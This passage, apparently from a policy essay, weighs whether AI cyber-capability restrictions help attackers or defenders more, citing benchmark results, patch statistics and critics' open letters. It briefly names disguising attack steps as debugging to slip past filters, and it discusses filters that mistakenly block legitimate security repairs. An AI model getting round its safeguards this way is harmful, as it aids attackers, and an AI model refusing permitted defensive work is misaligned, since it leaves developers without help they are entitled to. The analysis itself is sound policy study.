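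These cases partly support the restrictions. The criminals misused Claude even though open models that no company monitored already existed, presumably because Claude was better. Blocking someone like the ransomware seller could prevent attacks outright. But the cases also show that the restrictions of 2025 often failed.

Today's filters are much harder to get past with a direct request. The Hacker News describes a test of Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of simulated cyber operations. With no safeguards, the model completed 34 of 50 tasks. The safeguards for ordinary users blocked every task at the first prompt. Anthropic's Defense Access tier blocked 46 of the 50, while the Red Team tier blocked none. The test doesn't show how well the filters stop an attacker who disguises each step as debugging.

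Someone blocked by the filters may be able to use an open-weight model instead. Three open-weight models in CyberDualEval almost never refused a request for an exploit. An attacker can run such a model on a private machine, where no company can monitor the work or close the account. But there is little good evidence on how well these models carry out complete attacks. The best clues come from defenders such as Õunapuu, who used open-weight models to prove that a flaw was real, which an attacker would also have to do.

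A second calculation gives a rough idea of how much exploitation the restrictions prevent:

```
a = share of exploitation that depends on AI help
    x share of those attacks the filters interrupt
    x share of interrupted attackers with no adequate substitute
```

Suppose a fifth of exploitation depends on AI and the filters interrupt 90 per cent of that. If only one interrupted attacker in ten lacks a substitute, exploitation falls by 1.8 per cent, which is well above the break-even point in the mild case and far below it in the severe case. If half of them lack a substitute, it falls by 9 per cent, which is almost enough to break even in the severe case. The quality of the alternatives alone can therefore determine whether the restrictions leave software more vulnerable.

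### Flaws that weaker models can also find

During the June dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, could also identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi, has let anyone download earlier models in the series.

For flaws like these, blocking Fable 5 hardly hinders attackers, who can use Kimi instead. People usually draw this conclusion from the finding, and it counts against the restrictions. But the finding also weakens defenders' complaint, because if Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws, a developer whose request falls back to it loses very little.

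Attackers and developers may still react differently to the restrictions. An attacker who expects to make money will try another model, while a developer may skip an optional check. If nearly all attackers switch models and even a few developers skip the check, the restrictions do slightly more harm than good for this kind of flaw.

A weaker model can help a developer protect software if the developer uses it before an attacker does, even though an attacker needs only one flaw and a defender has to find them all. Suppose a parser has six flaws and a weaker model can find five. If the developer runs the model first and fixes all five, an attacker with the same model finds nothing, and only somebody with a stronger model can find the sixth. If the attacker runs it first, any one of the five may be enough. Mistaken blocks make it less likely that the developer checks first.

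Many people seem to be finding the same flaws independently. VulnCheck found that the number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Patrick Garrity, who wrote the analysis, had warned that other people would find and fix flaws before Anthropic disclosed them. Some of the duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own reports. But if other defenders are finding these flaws, attackers can probably find them too.

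The June test can't settle the argument about harder flaws, because it covered only the vulnerabilities in one report, and none was the high-uplift kind that Anthropic most wants to block. For that kind, an attacker has no easy substitute, and neither does a developer without verified access.

### The case for buying time

Anthropic's main argument for limiting its strongest models is that defenders should get to use them first. It describes Glasswing as a window for fixing flaws before similar models become widely available or reach malicious users. When it expanded the project, Anthropic wrote that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities were "around the corner" and that it expected some rivals to release theirs with fewer protections, SC Media reported in June.

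Although Schneier doubts Anthropic's claims about Mythos, he agrees in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favours defenders, provided they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

That condition is the obvious weak point. In early September, about 2,100 flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers were still awaiting a fix. The ledger recorded only 15 fixes over the next two months. At that pace, a six-month delay would let maintainers fix about 2 per cent of the flaws before attackers caught up. Even if nine out of ten fixes went unrecorded, the figure would be only about 20 per cent.

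Anthropic's strongest argument is that most of the benefit comes from its partners, who own the software they are searching and can fix what they find without waiting for a volunteer. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws found in Firefox, and by May, one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. An October headline in Infosecurity Magazine, citing Moody's, put the typical time to patch an exploited vulnerability at three months. A six-month delay would be twice that long, enough for many organisations to install the most important fixes.

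This is a good argument for keeping the hardest vulnerability searches and exploit development away from unverified users, but not for blocking repairs, since the purpose of the delay is to get software repaired. Yet Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said in October that the default safeguards "block most cyber work" while the company tried to reduce false positives for secure coding. Blocking that broadly slows repairs and uses up some of the time the safeguards are meant to provide for them.

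Suppose developers, unhindered, could fix 10 per cent of the remaining flaws each month. After six months, 53 per cent would remain. If mistaken blocks slowed them to 8 per cent a month, 61 per cent would remain. Defenders would still be better off than if attackers had got the same tools on the first day, but they would have fixed about a sixth fewer flaws than they could have.

### The case that defenders bear the burden

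The opposing view is that the restrictions burden law-abiding developers, while attackers can avoid them. Its best-known supporters argued this while Fable 5 was suspended in June. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, organised the open letter calling for the model's return. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders eventually signed it, and quotes Stamos as saying, "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research".

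The Independent's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* (2026) lists people from Adobe, Nvidia and Zoom among the signatories of a letter warning the White House about the ban. Chris Thompson of RemoteThreat makes a similar argument about the filters themselves.

Peter Swire, a former adviser to the Clinton and Obama administrations, told Stokel-Walker that banks and other critical infrastructure should be scanning their systems with the best AI available. He compared the controls on Fable 5 with those on encryption in the early 1990s, when the US government treated encryption products as munitions and tightly restricted their export.

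The US export controls on encryption in the 1990s are a worrying precedent because they left security flaws behind. American companies deliberately weakened the encryption in software they sold abroad. The government relaxed the rules by the end of the decade, but many websites still supported the weak encryption years later. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could force modern browsers to use it and then read the traffic, an attack they called FREAK. The comparison is limited, because those rules required companies to ship weak products, whereas AI filters only make some repairs harder.

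Supporters of restrictions can reasonably reply that an attacker who moves to another model may get worse results, spend longer on each target, or give up. Attackers with little skill, such as the ransomware seller, would lose the most because they depended most on AI. Anthropic says developers don't need verified access for everyday work.

Anthropic can also scan code for defenders, as it does with Claude Security and OSS Scanner. It has sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for everything in bulk. Scan results may also reach maintainers who would never have thought to ask an assistant.

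These services don't reach everyone affected by a block. Claude Security launched for Enterprise customers, and OSS Scanner accepts open-source projects that apply. A small company with a private image parser may have neither. Its developers use the ordinary assistant, with its ordinary filter, and are among the least likely to have a security specialist who could do the work by hand.

The argument for the restrictions weakens as open-weight models improve. If the best freely available model can already find a flaw, the restriction gives defenders no extra time to fix it, but a mistaken block still hinders a developer just as much. Anthropic's high-uplift rule allows for this in principle, but it helps developers only if the company keeps its filters up to date.
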